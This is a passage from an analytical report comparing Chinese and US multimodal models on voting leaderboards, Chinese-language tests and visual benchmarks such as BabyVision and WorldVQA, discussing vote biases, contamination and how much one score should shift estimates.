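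On 1 December, the gap was even smaller for image-to-video. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 by 12 points, which corresponds to winning 51.7% of direct votes between the two. It would take about 3,200 such votes to distinguish that from an even split.

The US position on image-to-video depends entirely on Google. Google made three of the top ten models, and Chinese developers made the other seven. Without Google, China would lead xAI, the next US developer, by 45 points. Google's leading model also had a lower median cost per video, at $0.70 compared with $1.54 for Kling 4.0.

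Automated tests can detect flaws that voters might miss or excuse, such as a ball that bounces oddly in a beautifully lit clip. VBench-2.0 uses AI models to examine generated videos in five areas: human figures, control over the content, creativity, physics and common sense. Every generator gets the same prompts, so a developer can find out whether its model struggles with, for example, the way objects fall.

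But an overall VBench-2.0 score depends on how its designers weight the five areas, and the AI judges make mistakes too. A model could lead on physics and still lose most votes because its videos look dull. No formula converts a gap in VBench-2.0 scores into rating points, so the two kinds of result are best reported side by side.

### Private testing and unequal vote counts

The best-known criticism of Arena is that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

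Picking the best of many scores partly selects for luck. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with an interval of ±16 points like the one for Dola-Seed-2.0 in February, the top variant will on average score about 16 points above its true level. That is nearly as large as the US lead on the Vision Arena on 15 February.

In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that companies had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the public model. In July 2026, Arena went further with Claude Fable 5 by recalculating the model's scores on the vision leaderboard and three others using only votes from 1 July onwards.

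New votes gradually correct for luck, but they don't remove every advantage of private testing. Real variants aren't equally good, and a company can use votes from private testing to find the one visitors like most. That variant will probably keep doing well after release, even if it is no more accurate than the others.

Private testing also helps Chinese companies. Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 both had the preliminary tag when they took the lead on the video leaderboards, so their developers had tested them anonymously.

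Critics also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones. Vote counts in the Vision Arena were very uneven. On 22 August 2025, Arena added one model from the French company Mistral and three Chinese models to the leaderboard. By 6 October, Mistral's model had 30,466 votes, while Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, StepFun's Step 3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5V each had between 3,000 and 3,200. Qwen-VL-Max and Mistral's model are both closed, so showing closed models more often can't fully explain the gap.

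Fewer votes make a model's rating less certain but don't lower it. The intervals were ±9 for Mistral's model and ±13 for the three Chinese models. When the real difference between countries is 20 or 30 points, that extra uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether a Chinese model has caught up.

### Style, correctness and the people who vote

A voter may prefer a clear, confident answer even when it is wrong. Someone who asks about a rash in a photo usually can't tell which of two diagnoses is right. Style matters especially for open-ended requests such as captions and jokes.

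Some of the April ratings are hard to explain by correctness alone. A chat version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was rated 34 points above GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, even though GPT-5 is much better at difficult problems. Kimi K2.5 was rated 18 points above GPT-5.2 at high effort, although GPT-5.2 scored one point higher on MMMU-Pro. Voters' tastes can therefore raise a Chinese model's rating relative to a US model's.

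Arena adjusts its chat ratings for style by estimating how much features such as length and formatting affect votes, then removing that effect. In August 2025, it switched off the adjustment by default on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Style adjustment can stop a model from gaining points through long answers or neat headings, but it can't detect a wrong answer.

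Arena made another correction in May 2026. Since March, it had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and on 12 May it began to count those votes. It had found that voters were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to.

Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In simplified form, with p for the advantage of the left-hand position and s for the advantage of coming from the same company:

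P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + p + s)/400))

Here A is the model on the left. The term s is positive if only A comes from the same company as the earlier model, negative if only B does, and otherwise zero. In votes from ordinary battles, p and s are zero. The calculation estimates p and s from the votes together with the ratings. If s were 20 points, a model would win 52.9% of votes against an equally good rival just because the user had been chatting with another model from its company.

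If most people on Arena start their chats with US models, the same-company bias would help US companies more often than Chinese ones. Arena didn't publish the size of either bias, so their effect on the gap is unknown. The correction covers the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but not those for generated images and video. It also came too late to affect the Vision Arena snapshots from February and March.

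Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. In January 2026, it began applying its other filters more consistently, including one for votes where an answer reveals which company made the model. It found that this changed the rankings very little.

The voters also differ between leaderboards. Arena's voters are visitors who choose their own prompts. On its video leaderboards, members of a Discord community could once vote on clips that others had requested, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Artificial Analysis' image editing ratings combine public votes from before 2026 with votes from a panel recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

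A Chinese shop owner who needs a poster with correctly drawn Chinese characters might rank the image generators quite differently from either group. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting platform built for Chinese users.

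## Chinese-language tests and the evaluators behind them

US models have mostly kept their lead in image understanding when the questions and judges are Chinese. In 2025, a US model led Chinese-language tests from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) and the evaluation project SuperCLUE by about 5 to 8 points out of 100. Chinese models did better on some parts, such as reading Chinese characters and explaining Chinese jokes. These rankings don't include the same questions in English, so they don't measure how much the language changes the gap.

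### The Hong Kong studies

HKU's business school published its first image study, *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts* by Jiang, Li and Xu, in January 2025. The study tested 20 Chinese and US models on tasks such as reading a banner, interpreting a chart and writing a bedtime story about a photo. Some prompts asked for something harmful, to test how the models responded.

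*Seeing and Understanding*, a later conference paper by Li, Jiang and colleagues, explains the method in more detail. The test has more than 170 questions with fixed answers, mainly from China's 2024 school and college entrance exams, and more than 220 open-ended ones. At least three of the 20 raters scored each open-ended answer from 1 to 7. HKU converted these ratings to a 100-point scale by dividing by seven, so the worst possible answer gets about 14 points and the scores aren't percentages of correct answers.

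| Area | Best US model | Best Chinese model | US lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and recognition | GPT-4o, 75.1 | Qwen-VL, 72.9 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning and analysis | GPT-4o, 66.1 | Qwen-VL, 61.1 | 5.0 |
| Aesthetics and creativity | GPT-4o, 82.6 | InternVL2, 79.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety and responsibility | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77.1 | DeepSeek-VL, 71.1 | 6.0 |
| Average of all four | GPT-4o, 73.7 | Hailuo AI, 68.6 | 5.1 |

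Claude came second overall with 72.2. MiniMax's Hailuo AI came third, but HKU tested it through its website with online search switched on, which may have helped it.

Leaving out the safety scores makes little difference to the US lead. Without them, Qwen-VL becomes the best Chinese model, and GPT-4o leads it by 4.8 points. The safety scores could have exaggerated the lead because many Chinese models responded to risky prompts with an error code or a stock warning, while Claude and Gemini tended to explain their refusals. Five Chinese models each left at least five prompts unanswered.

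In a second study, *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on questions that combine text and images. In one question, roller coaster riders must be over 1.5 metres tall, and the model must decide whether the person in a photo may ride. Other questions cover logic, school subjects and the meaning of cartoons. The raters were 29 graduate students from Chinese universities.

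GPT-5 scored 91 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 85, both in "thinking" mode (extended reasoning). Among models without that mode, GPT-4.1 scored 90 and Doubao scored 82.

Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released as a text-only model, scored 76, one point more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either a different model processed the images, or Llama could answer many of the questions from the text alone. These scores and the 6-point US lead are therefore weaker evidence about image understanding than they seem.

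HKU wrote more than 300 new questions for its next study. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models in *Annual Report on the Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models*, and art and design specialists helped judge answers about composition and mood. Gemini 3 Pro came first with about 6.3 out of 7 across perception, reasoning and aesthetics, according to the full report in Chinese. Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and StepFun's Step-1o-Turbo-Vision were also in the top group, along with Google's models.

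Chinese models led on safety this time. Doubao Seed 1.6 scored 6.29 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models scored 6.15 to 6.22, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 models did poorly. The questions had also changed since the first study, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models had become safer.

The 2026 report's results may not apply outside China. One sample question is how to care for a plant in a photo, probably an opium poppy. The reference answer includes a warning that mainland Chinese law bans growing opium poppies, even as ornamental flowers. The safety score therefore partly measures knowledge of Chinese law, which is more useful to a company operating in China than to one in the United States.

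### SuperCLUE-VLM

SuperCLUE is a project of CLUE benchmark, a Chinese evaluation group. SuperCLUE-VLM, its test for models that process images, covers basic cognition, visual reasoning and practical applications through 20 types of tasks.

In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 83.64 points. The best Chinese model, SenseNova V6.5 Pro, scored 75.35, according to its developer, SenseTime (2026). The US lead was about 8.3 points.

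SenseTime correctly announced the result as first place in China, but the headline did not indicate that a US model was well ahead. SenseTime did report that some Chinese models matched Gemini 3 Pro on basic cognition, while most still clearly trailed the leading models on visual reasoning.

Seekool's *Chinese Visual Models Benchmark* (2026) reports that by February 2026, models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had overtaken GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in "key categories". Seekool, a news aggregator, gives no scores and doesn't mention Gemini. Google had held the US lead two months earlier, so beating OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't be enough to put China ahead. The report is therefore weak evidence that China has overtaken the US, though it fits with Chinese models' strong results against those two companies on other visual tests.

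### FlagEval-Arena

Zheng and colleagues built FlagEval-Arena at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence because they thought Arena's voters were skewed too far toward English speakers and technical users. They launched it in September 2024 and promoted it on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. New users can start from sample prompts instead of writing their own.

Voting works much as it does on Arena, except that voters can also mark the answer they prefer as better or much better. Ties of any kind made up 15% of votes, compared with 36% in a sample from Arena.

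The ratings below are from March 2025.

| Task | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Leader and gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | GPT-4o, 1,063.8 | Hunyuan-Vision, 1,047.4 | US, 16.4 |
| Images from text | DALL-E 3, 1,009.5 | Kolors, 1,076.3 | China, 66.8 |
| Video from text | Runway Gen-3, 1,078.4 | Kling 1.5, 1,173.6 | China, 95.2 |

On questions about images, GPT-4o would win about 52% of votes against Tencent's Hunyuan-Vision. GPT-4o had only 241 votes, and the gap has a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so the two models may have been equally popular.

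The Chinese lead in image generation is too large to explain by chance, but the only US generator among the six in the published ranking was DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. Voters may well have preferred Chinese models for their style or their handling of Chinese prompts, but this comparison can't show whether the lead comes from those preferences or from the absence of newer US generators.

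Zheng and colleagues deliberately included mainly Chinese models, which makes the site more useful for choosing between Chinese products but less useful for measuring the gap between Chinese and US models.

### Do Chinese judges favour Chinese models?

In HKU's first study, Chinese raters gave the US a slightly larger lead than an American AI judge did. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore the answers using the same criteria, except safety. GPT-4o led Qwen-VL by 4.8 points with human raters and by 3.7 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores overall, which left less room for differences at the top.

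The choice of judge made a larger difference to individual models. On aesthetics and creativity, Claude trailed Qwen-VL by 2.1 points when humans judged but led by 4.4 when GPT-4.1 did.

Some of GPT-4.1's ratings were clearly wrong. One picture shows a yellow apple, a green apple, a yellow pear and the chemical symbol for a chloride ion. The joke is that the Chinese for "chloride ion" sounds like "green pear", which completes the set. Claude's explanation was that the words sounded like "pineapple" in English. GPT-4.1 gave this explanation 7 out of 7 for both accuracy and cultural understanding, while the human raters gave it 3.67 and 1.67.

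Human judges have biases too. Headings, lists and bold text were more strongly associated with winning votes on FlagEval-Arena than on Arena. Zheng and colleagues caution that neatly formatted answers may also be more thorough, so voters weren't necessarily rewarding the formatting itself. GPT-4o still ranked first on questions about images after an adjustment for style.

### Three reasons the gap might shift

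Chinese models could score higher on a Chinese-language test because they read Chinese text in images better, because they know more about Chinese culture, or because of how the evaluator chose the models and questions.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. In HKU's first study, Qwen-VL and InternVL2 did best at reading Chinese characters. When shown a banner supporting Beijing's Olympic bid, one model misread a single character in "Beijing", and another produced a completely different slogan about Macau's return to China. But reading Chinese characters was only one of 22 tasks, and GPT-4o led on perception overall.

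Cultural knowledge seems to help Chinese models more consistently. Step-1V was strong at recognising landmarks, artworks and other cultural objects, and Chinese models were better at explaining memes based on puns or sarcasm.

Qwen-VL also led on the exam questions, averaging 61.7% across six subjects to GPT-4o's 54.8%. It did especially well in history (83.3% to 70.0%). The published percentages fit a total of 169 questions, of which Qwen-VL answered 102 correctly and GPT-4o 93. A difference of nine questions could easily be due to chance. The average also gives biology and physics the same weight, although biology seems to have had only 14 questions and physics about 35.

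A text-only study gives stronger evidence that Chinese models know more about Chinese culture. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six Chinese and four US models 629 questions about subjects such as history, opera and poetry, with online search and extended reasoning switched off.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Average Chinese lead in points |
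|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.7 |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.4 |

The Chinese models led by about 8 points when scores were weighted by the number of questions. GPT-5.1 was asked for three poems about the winter solstice and gave one about a spring festival and another about snow on a river.

That lead is a difference between country averages, so it doesn't measure the gap between each country's best models. Contamination may also have increased it, because the questions came from a 2018 contest at a college in Xiamen and were available online. Moonshot's Kimi K2 got all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions right, which could reflect excellent knowledge or memorised answers.

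Even if the lead is real, a model that knows a poem may not recognise a painting of the scene the poem describes. The study supports the cultural explanation in general but can't show how much culture changes the gap on images.

Two HKU tests also provide good evidence that an evaluator's choices affect rankings. In HKU's 2025 reasoning study, GPT models took four of the top five places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked below 20th. In HKU's 2026 report, Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top and GPT models were in the middle of the international group. Different questions and scoring probably explain much of this reversal. Language and the evaluator's nationality don't explain it, because both tests were in Chinese and came from the same laboratory.

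The choice of model version can matter just as much. In 2025, HKU ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro first and GPT-5 second on reasoning with Chinese text alone. According to HKU's announcement in Chinese, the second-placed model was GPT-5 in automatic mode, which tied with Doubao on the image test. The US lead on images came from GPT-5's thinking mode, so these results are not enough to conclude that China led on text and the US on images.

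When US and Chinese evaluators agree on a result, it is less likely to come from either side's evaluation choices. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 models ranked lower with Chinese users than their strength in English would suggest, and that Arena's ranking for Chinese prompts showed the same pattern. Their lower ranking probably comes from the language itself or the kinds of questions people ask in Chinese.

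### A test that could separate the explanations

A bilingual test can't isolate the effect of language if the questions differ between the two languages. Ophthalmology Times describes a test of 316 questions about eye conditions, each with an image. The 175 English questions came from a specialist course and the 141 Chinese ones from an exam for senior doctors. If a model did worse in Chinese, the cause could be the language or a harder exam.

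A better test would ask about the same images in both languages. It would also have two versions of any image that contains text, such as a menu in English and the same menu in Chinese. Questions about Chinese culture would have a separate score. With two hypothetical models, the results might be:

| Questions | US model | Chinese model | US lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, all in English | 80% | 74% | 6 |
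| General, with only the question in Chinese | 79% | 75% | 4 |
| General, with the question and the text in the image in Chinese | 74% | 75% | −1 |
| Chinese culture, all in English | 65% | 72% | −7 |

Asking the questions in Chinese reduces the US lead by 2 points, and translating the text in the images into Chinese reduces it by another 5. The gap on cultural questions differs by 13 points from the gap on general questions in the same language.

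The cultural questions might also differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should add a matching set about American culture. If knowledge of culture explains the shift, the US lead should grow on that set. Bilingual reviewers would need to check the translations. Puns such as the one about the green pear don't work in translation, so they need a separate Chinese-only score.

These figures also suggest that an evaluator could change which country leads just by changing the mix of general and cultural questions. If the cultural gap is the same when the questions are in Chinese, a test with 80% general questions from the second row and 20% cultural ones would put the US ahead by 1.8 points, while an even split would put China ahead by 1.5.

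A US team and a Chinese team could check for the evaluator's influence by each writing half of the questions and running the same models on all of them. If the gap differed between the two halves, the choice of questions would be a likely cause.

Such a test would need to be larger than HKU's. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, an evaluator would need about 600 questions in each language to tell a 5-point change in the gap from no change. Using the same images in both languages would reduce that number if the models tend to fail on the same images in each.

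### Evaluators' interests

Evaluators in both countries have interests that could affect their results. China's government helped fund the work on FlagEval-Arena, and one author of HKU's 2026 report works for Linklogis, a Chinese financial technology company. In the US, Arena depends on AI companies to supply models for its rankings, and CAISI is part of the government that restricts chip exports to China.

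These interests could favour either a large or a small gap. American officials could use a large US lead to argue that the export restrictions work, or a small one to argue for stricter rules. In China, a small gap would be good publicity for the country's AI companies, but a laboratory could use a large one to ask for more funding.

Evaluators have also published results that favour the other country's models. HKU and SuperCLUE put US models first on images, and Arena gave ByteDance a large lead in video in May 2026. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but an evaluator could still understate the other country's lead.

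Evaluators can help readers check for bias by disclosing funding sources and authors' employers, which show who might benefit from a result. Disclosing any payments from ranked companies would be at least as important. Evaluators should also explain why they left out any leading models.

Li and colleagues report that all their raters were in China and acknowledge that this could affect scores for beauty or creativity. They told raters not to guess which model had written an answer. Separate scores from raters in China and the US would show whether any difference in taste affects the gap.

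The questions, along with each model's answers and scores, are the most useful things for evaluators to publish. Readers could then remove the cultural questions or change the weights and recalculate the gap. OpenDFM's *MULTI*, a Chinese test based on exam questions with images, has a public dataset and code. But publishing the questions raises the risk of contamination. An evaluator who wants to keep them secret could publish a random sample and let an outside team, ideally from the other country, inspect the rest.

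## What a single task shows about general capability

A result on one task is weak evidence about the overall gap between Chinese and US models. In early 2026, the best US model led by 19.5 points on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, but by only 1.1 points on WorldVQA, a test of naming what a picture shows. A single score is still some evidence, because models that do well on one visual test tend to do well on others. But for a reader who already knows the results of many tests, one more result should usually change the estimated overall gap by little more than a point.

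### Two tests with very different gaps

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *BabyVision* to test visual skills that people develop before or alongside language. They took task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, chose about 100 example pictures, and searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer.

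This produced 388 questions of 22 types, such as following a line through a tangle, finding the odd one out in a grid and counting the blocks in a stack. About a third are multiple-choice. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max checks each answer against the key. Sixteen adults scored 94.1%.

The best-known BabyVision result is that most leading models do worse than three-year-olds. According to The Decoder, three-year-olds scored about 40%, Gemini 3 Pro about 45% and six-year-olds about 65%. That comparison used a short version with 20 questions, so each question was worth 5 percentage points. All the children came from one school population.

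*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026) has 3,500 questions, each of which requires naming something in a picture, such as a bird, a temple, a handbag or a game character. The answer must be specific, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a bichon frise. The researchers excluded questions that require reading text, doing arithmetic or knowing a second fact. They all work at Moonshot AI.

The overall WorldVQA scores exclude questions about famous people because closed models often refuse to name them. About 3,000 questions remain, nearly eight times as many as BabyVision has.

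The highest-scoring Chinese models were ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 on BabyVision, with 30.2%, and Kimi K2.5 on WorldVQA, with 46.3%. The table compares three US models with them. The ± figures are 95% intervals from the error formula used for the exam-style tests, and they assume that the errors of the two models in each comparison are independent.

| US model | BabyVision score | Leader and gap in points | WorldVQA score | Leader and gap in points |
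|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | US, 19.5 ± 6.8 | 47.4% | US, 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | US, 4.2 ± 6.6 | 28.0% | China, 18.3 ± 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | China, 16.0 ± 5.7 | 36.8% | China, 9.5 ± 2.5 |

With Gemini as the US model, the US has a large lead on BabyVision, and WorldVQA is too close to call. With GPT-5.2, BabyVision is too close to call, and China has a large lead on WorldVQA. With only Claude, China appears to lead on both.

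GPT-5.2 scored low on WorldVQA because it got most of the questions wrong, not because it declined to answer them. It declined 5.4% of the questions and was right on 29.5% of those it attempted, compared with 47.3% for Kimi K2.5.

The measured US lead also depends on which Chinese model is tested. Chen and colleagues didn't test Kimi K2.5, and using Moonshot's own score for it would cut the lead from 19.5 points to 13.2.

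Even within BabyVision, Gemini's lead over Doubao ranges from 7 points on spotting fine differences to 29 on spatial tasks. Doubao beat Gemini on four of the 22 task types, including finding two identical figures and continuing a pattern of rotations. A different mix of puzzles could easily have produced a gap of 10 or 25 points between the same two models.

### Newer scores

In *ResVision* (November 2026), Zhan, Xu and colleagues ran both tests on four newer Chinese models. They first gave each model the original picture, then added two aids that involve no training. One resizes the picture according to how much fine detail it contains. The other lets the model zoom in on an area and returns the enlarged part with the whole picture.

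| Model | BabyVision | BabyVision with both aids | WorldVQA | WorldVQA with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.1% | 80.8% | 50.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 77.8% | 27.7% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.5% | 59.4% | 32.4% | 32.8% |

Alibaba also reports high BabyVision scores. Its model card for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, lists a score of 65.7%, or 85.6% when the model can run code. The same card lists 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

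Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both beat Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% on BabyVision, but they came out more than six months later. Neither source gives a BabyVision score for a US model newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so the current gap is unknown. On WorldVQA, Moonshot's July table had Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3.

### Does the score measure the skill?

A score supports a claim about general capability only if it reflects the skill the test is named after and that skill is evidence of other skills.

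The first inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. BabyVision is meant to measure basic visual ability, but its scores also depend heavily on how images are prepared for the model. Resizing alone raised the four Chinese models' scores by 15 to 24 points, about as much as the original US lead of 19.5 points. Some of Gemini's advantage could therefore come from how Google's service prepares images. Nobody has published the same experiment on Gemini.

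A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model failed to encode the relevant information in the picture. Zhan and colleagues made strips with 6 to 20 objects, which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next encodes as a row of ten visual tokens. A simple program trained on the encoded strips recovered the correct number every time. The model's own count was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten objects, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more. The encoded strips contained the information needed to count the objects, but the language part of the model couldn't use it.

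Naming tests have a similar problem when a question requires both recognition and factual knowledge. A model may fail to give a company's founding date because it didn't recognise the logo or because it never learned the date. *SimpleVQA* (2025) separates these causes by following a wrong answer with a simpler question about what the picture shows. If the model fails that too, *SimpleVQA* attributes the error to poor understanding of the image. WorldVQA avoids most of the problem by asking only for names, which makes its scores easier to interpret but limits what they measure.

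How a team selects questions can also change what a test measures. *WorldBench* (2026) has 2,000 questions on subjects from living things to charts, which its team wrote so that leading models would answer them incorrectly. This keeps a test hard, but it puts the models used for the selection at a disadvantage. If a team checked its questions only against US models, Chinese models would look better than they are, because the test would leave out some questions that US models get right and Chinese models get wrong.

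WorldVQA spread that disadvantage across five leading models by discarding the questions all five answered correctly and some of the other easy ones.

### Contamination and training for one test

Contamination can raise a score without improving the skill. Zhou and colleagues compared their pictures with two large public collections of web images and replaced near-duplicates, often with new screenshots from videos. This reduces the risk for models trained before the test came out, but not for models trained later. 3,000 of the questions can now be downloaded through the *WorldVQA* dataset card, and BabyVision's questions are also public.

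A developer can also train a model on puzzles that resemble a test without using the test itself. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 new BabyVision-style puzzles and trained a small Qwen model on them for about three days with eight AI chips. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, a 4.8-point gain that is larger than GPT-5.2's lead over Doubao.

The model got better at certain puzzles but not at seeing in general. Its score on completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, while its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly improves reasoning in words, which helps little with following a line.

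Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models show how hard it is to recognise such training from outside. According to Qwen's release page, Qwen3.6-27B came out on 22 April 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August. The table gives their scores on five picture tests, without code. ERQA tests visual reasoning for robots, and RealWorldQA consists of questions about everyday scenes.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
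|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 28.9% | 65.7% | 36.8 | 1.55 |
| MathVision | 85.1% | 90.0% | 4.9 | 0.45 |
| CharXiv | 78.4% | 83.7% | 5.3 | 0.35 |
| RealWorldQA | 84.1% | 85.9% | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| ERQA | 62.5% | 65.5% | 3.0 | 0.13 |

Scores on BabyVision rose more than three times as much as scores on any other test in the table, even when measured in log-odds. Training on similar puzzles would produce this pattern.

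A real improvement in handling fine detail would also produce this pattern. When Zhan and colleagues gave Kimi K3 their two aids, without any training, its score rose by 25.7 points on BabyVision but only 1.9 on RealWorldQA. Qwen3.8-27B also gained 20.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test, where small icons matter. The jump is therefore not good evidence of training for the test, although it doesn't rule that out.

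Testing a model on new questions made in the same way as the old ones would help show whether it is contaminated, because a contaminated model should do worse on the new questions. The comparison needs an uncontaminated model as a reference, because new questions can differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues' 1,400 puzzles came from nearly the same process as BabyVision, yet the small Qwen model scored 34.2% on them before training and only 13.1% on BabyVision itself.

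### When a competitor builds the test

Moonshot could have favoured its own models on WorldVQA in several ways, even without meaning to. It drew the first list of things to name from internal word lists, which could overlap with what its models learned. It used Kimi and GPT to suggest more. It also made 36% of the things to name specific to China, which probably helps Chinese models against US ones.

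Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat the next-best Chinese model, from ByteDance, by 11.4 points. Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL scored 23.5%, half of K2.5's score. So the advantage was specific to Moonshot and not shared by Chinese developers generally.

Kimi K3's lead on WorldVQA still probably reflects a real skill. In *ResVision*, K3 also had the highest score of the four Chinese models on SimpleVQA, which a different team made. It led by 8.5 points there, compared with 5.4 on WorldVQA. If Moonshot's choices had produced the whole lead, it should have been smaller on SimpleVQA.

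Google could also have had an advantage. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each picture clearly supported its answer, and Gemini may have been more likely to approve pictures it recognised. The 1.1-point gap is small enough that either company's influence could have reversed it.

BabyVision also has co-authors from the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot and StepFun. But Google's model came first by 15 points, which suggests the co-authors didn't design the test to favor their employers.

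### Clock reading

Otherwise strong models can be weak at a single task, such as reading a clock with hands. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard from around the end of 2025, lists scores of 90.7% for people, 39.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, 32.8% for GPT-5 Chat and 28.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. These percentages fit a test of 180 clocks. If that is right, Qwen3-VL's 6.6-point lead over GPT-5 Chat has a margin of error of about ±10 points and could be due to chance.

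By April 2026, a US model had the top score for reading analogue clocks. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reported figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index of 50.6% for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and 90.1% for people. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so the best current score may be much higher.

Claude Opus 4.6 came last on ClockBench in that report, but in the same month it ranked first on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. Someone who knew only one of these results would have badly misjudged how good Claude was with images.

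The weakness is also specific. The Decoder reports that when a model read the time correctly, it almost always answered the follow-up questions correctly, such as adding hours or changing the time zone. More reasoning didn't help with reading the clock. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before it answers scored 14.4%, 25 points below the version that doesn't, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 11.1%, well below GPT-5 Chat. An evaluator who always picks the version that is stronger overall would have picked the version that was worse at reading clocks.

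Developers can probably fix such a weakness without changing much else. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) tested a very small Qwen model, with four billion parameters, on computer-drawn clocks. The model gave the time to within a minute on 16.8% of them, and on 67.2% when it used a method designed for reading dials. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.0%. The Chinese model's 45-point lead on clocks does not show that it is better than Gemini overall.

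Even a good clock score may not mean that a model has learned to read clocks. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 extra training on clock pictures, then tested it on different clocks to see whether it had learned the skill or only the patterns in its training data. They found that its ability to generalise was limited.

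Javier Conde, one of Fu's co-authors, drew a wider conclusion from these failures, telling IEEE Spectrum (2025) that people can't take model performance for granted. The magazine also reported the researchers' concern that similar failures could do more harm in medical imaging or self-driving cars. This is a good reason to test models on medical images, but a low clock score doesn't show that a model will fail on them. Scoring well on university questions didn't show that a model could read a clock either.

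### How much do tests agree?

One good reason to take single tests more seriously is that larger models with better training tend to improve at most things, so a high score on one test makes high scores on others more likely. Zhou and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models that are better at naming things are also better at harder visual tasks, but the published scores allow a rough answer.

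At least seven models have scores on both BabyVision and WorldVQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, the largest Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Moonshot's small Kimi-VL. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval is wide because there are so few models, running from about 0.01 to 0.96.

Much of that correlation comes from weak models that do badly on both tests. Among the four strongest models, it drops to 0.48. Comparisons between countries are nearly always about the strongest models, so the lower figure is more relevant, though four models are far too few to measure the correlation well.

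*ResVision* reports scores for its four Chinese models on 29 picture tests, all from the same set-up. Without the aids, Kimi K3 has the highest average and the highest score on 20 of the 29 tests, so its strength is general.

GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have almost equal averages, at 72.2 and 72.0. But Qwen leads by 6.7 points on BabyVision and GLM leads by 17.1 on WorldVQA, so comparing them on either test alone would show a gap that is almost absent from their averages.

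The other five pairs of models differ by 3.5 to 7.3 points on average. For those pairs, a single test ranks the two models in the same order as the average about 80% of the time (116 of 145 comparisons). In the remaining comparisons, the test reverses the order or shows a tie.

A common factor measures how much all the tests agree. It gives each model a single number, chosen to explain as much as possible of how the models differ across the tests. When the 29 tests are put on the same scale, one factor explains about 55% of the differences among the four models. With only four models, even unrelated tests would give about 43% on average.

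Visual tests vary in how strongly they correlate with this factor. The correlation is 0.93 for BabyVision, 0.75 for WorldVQA and close to zero for RealWorldQA. BabyVision may therefore be a better guide to general strength than most single tests, at least among these four models. A reliable estimate would need dozens of models from both countries.

### What one new score should change

Suppose a reader has looked at many tests and estimates that the US leads by 3 points on average. A new test then comes out with a different gap. The reader should move the estimate part of the way towards the new result:

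new estimate = old estimate + w × (new gap − old estimate)

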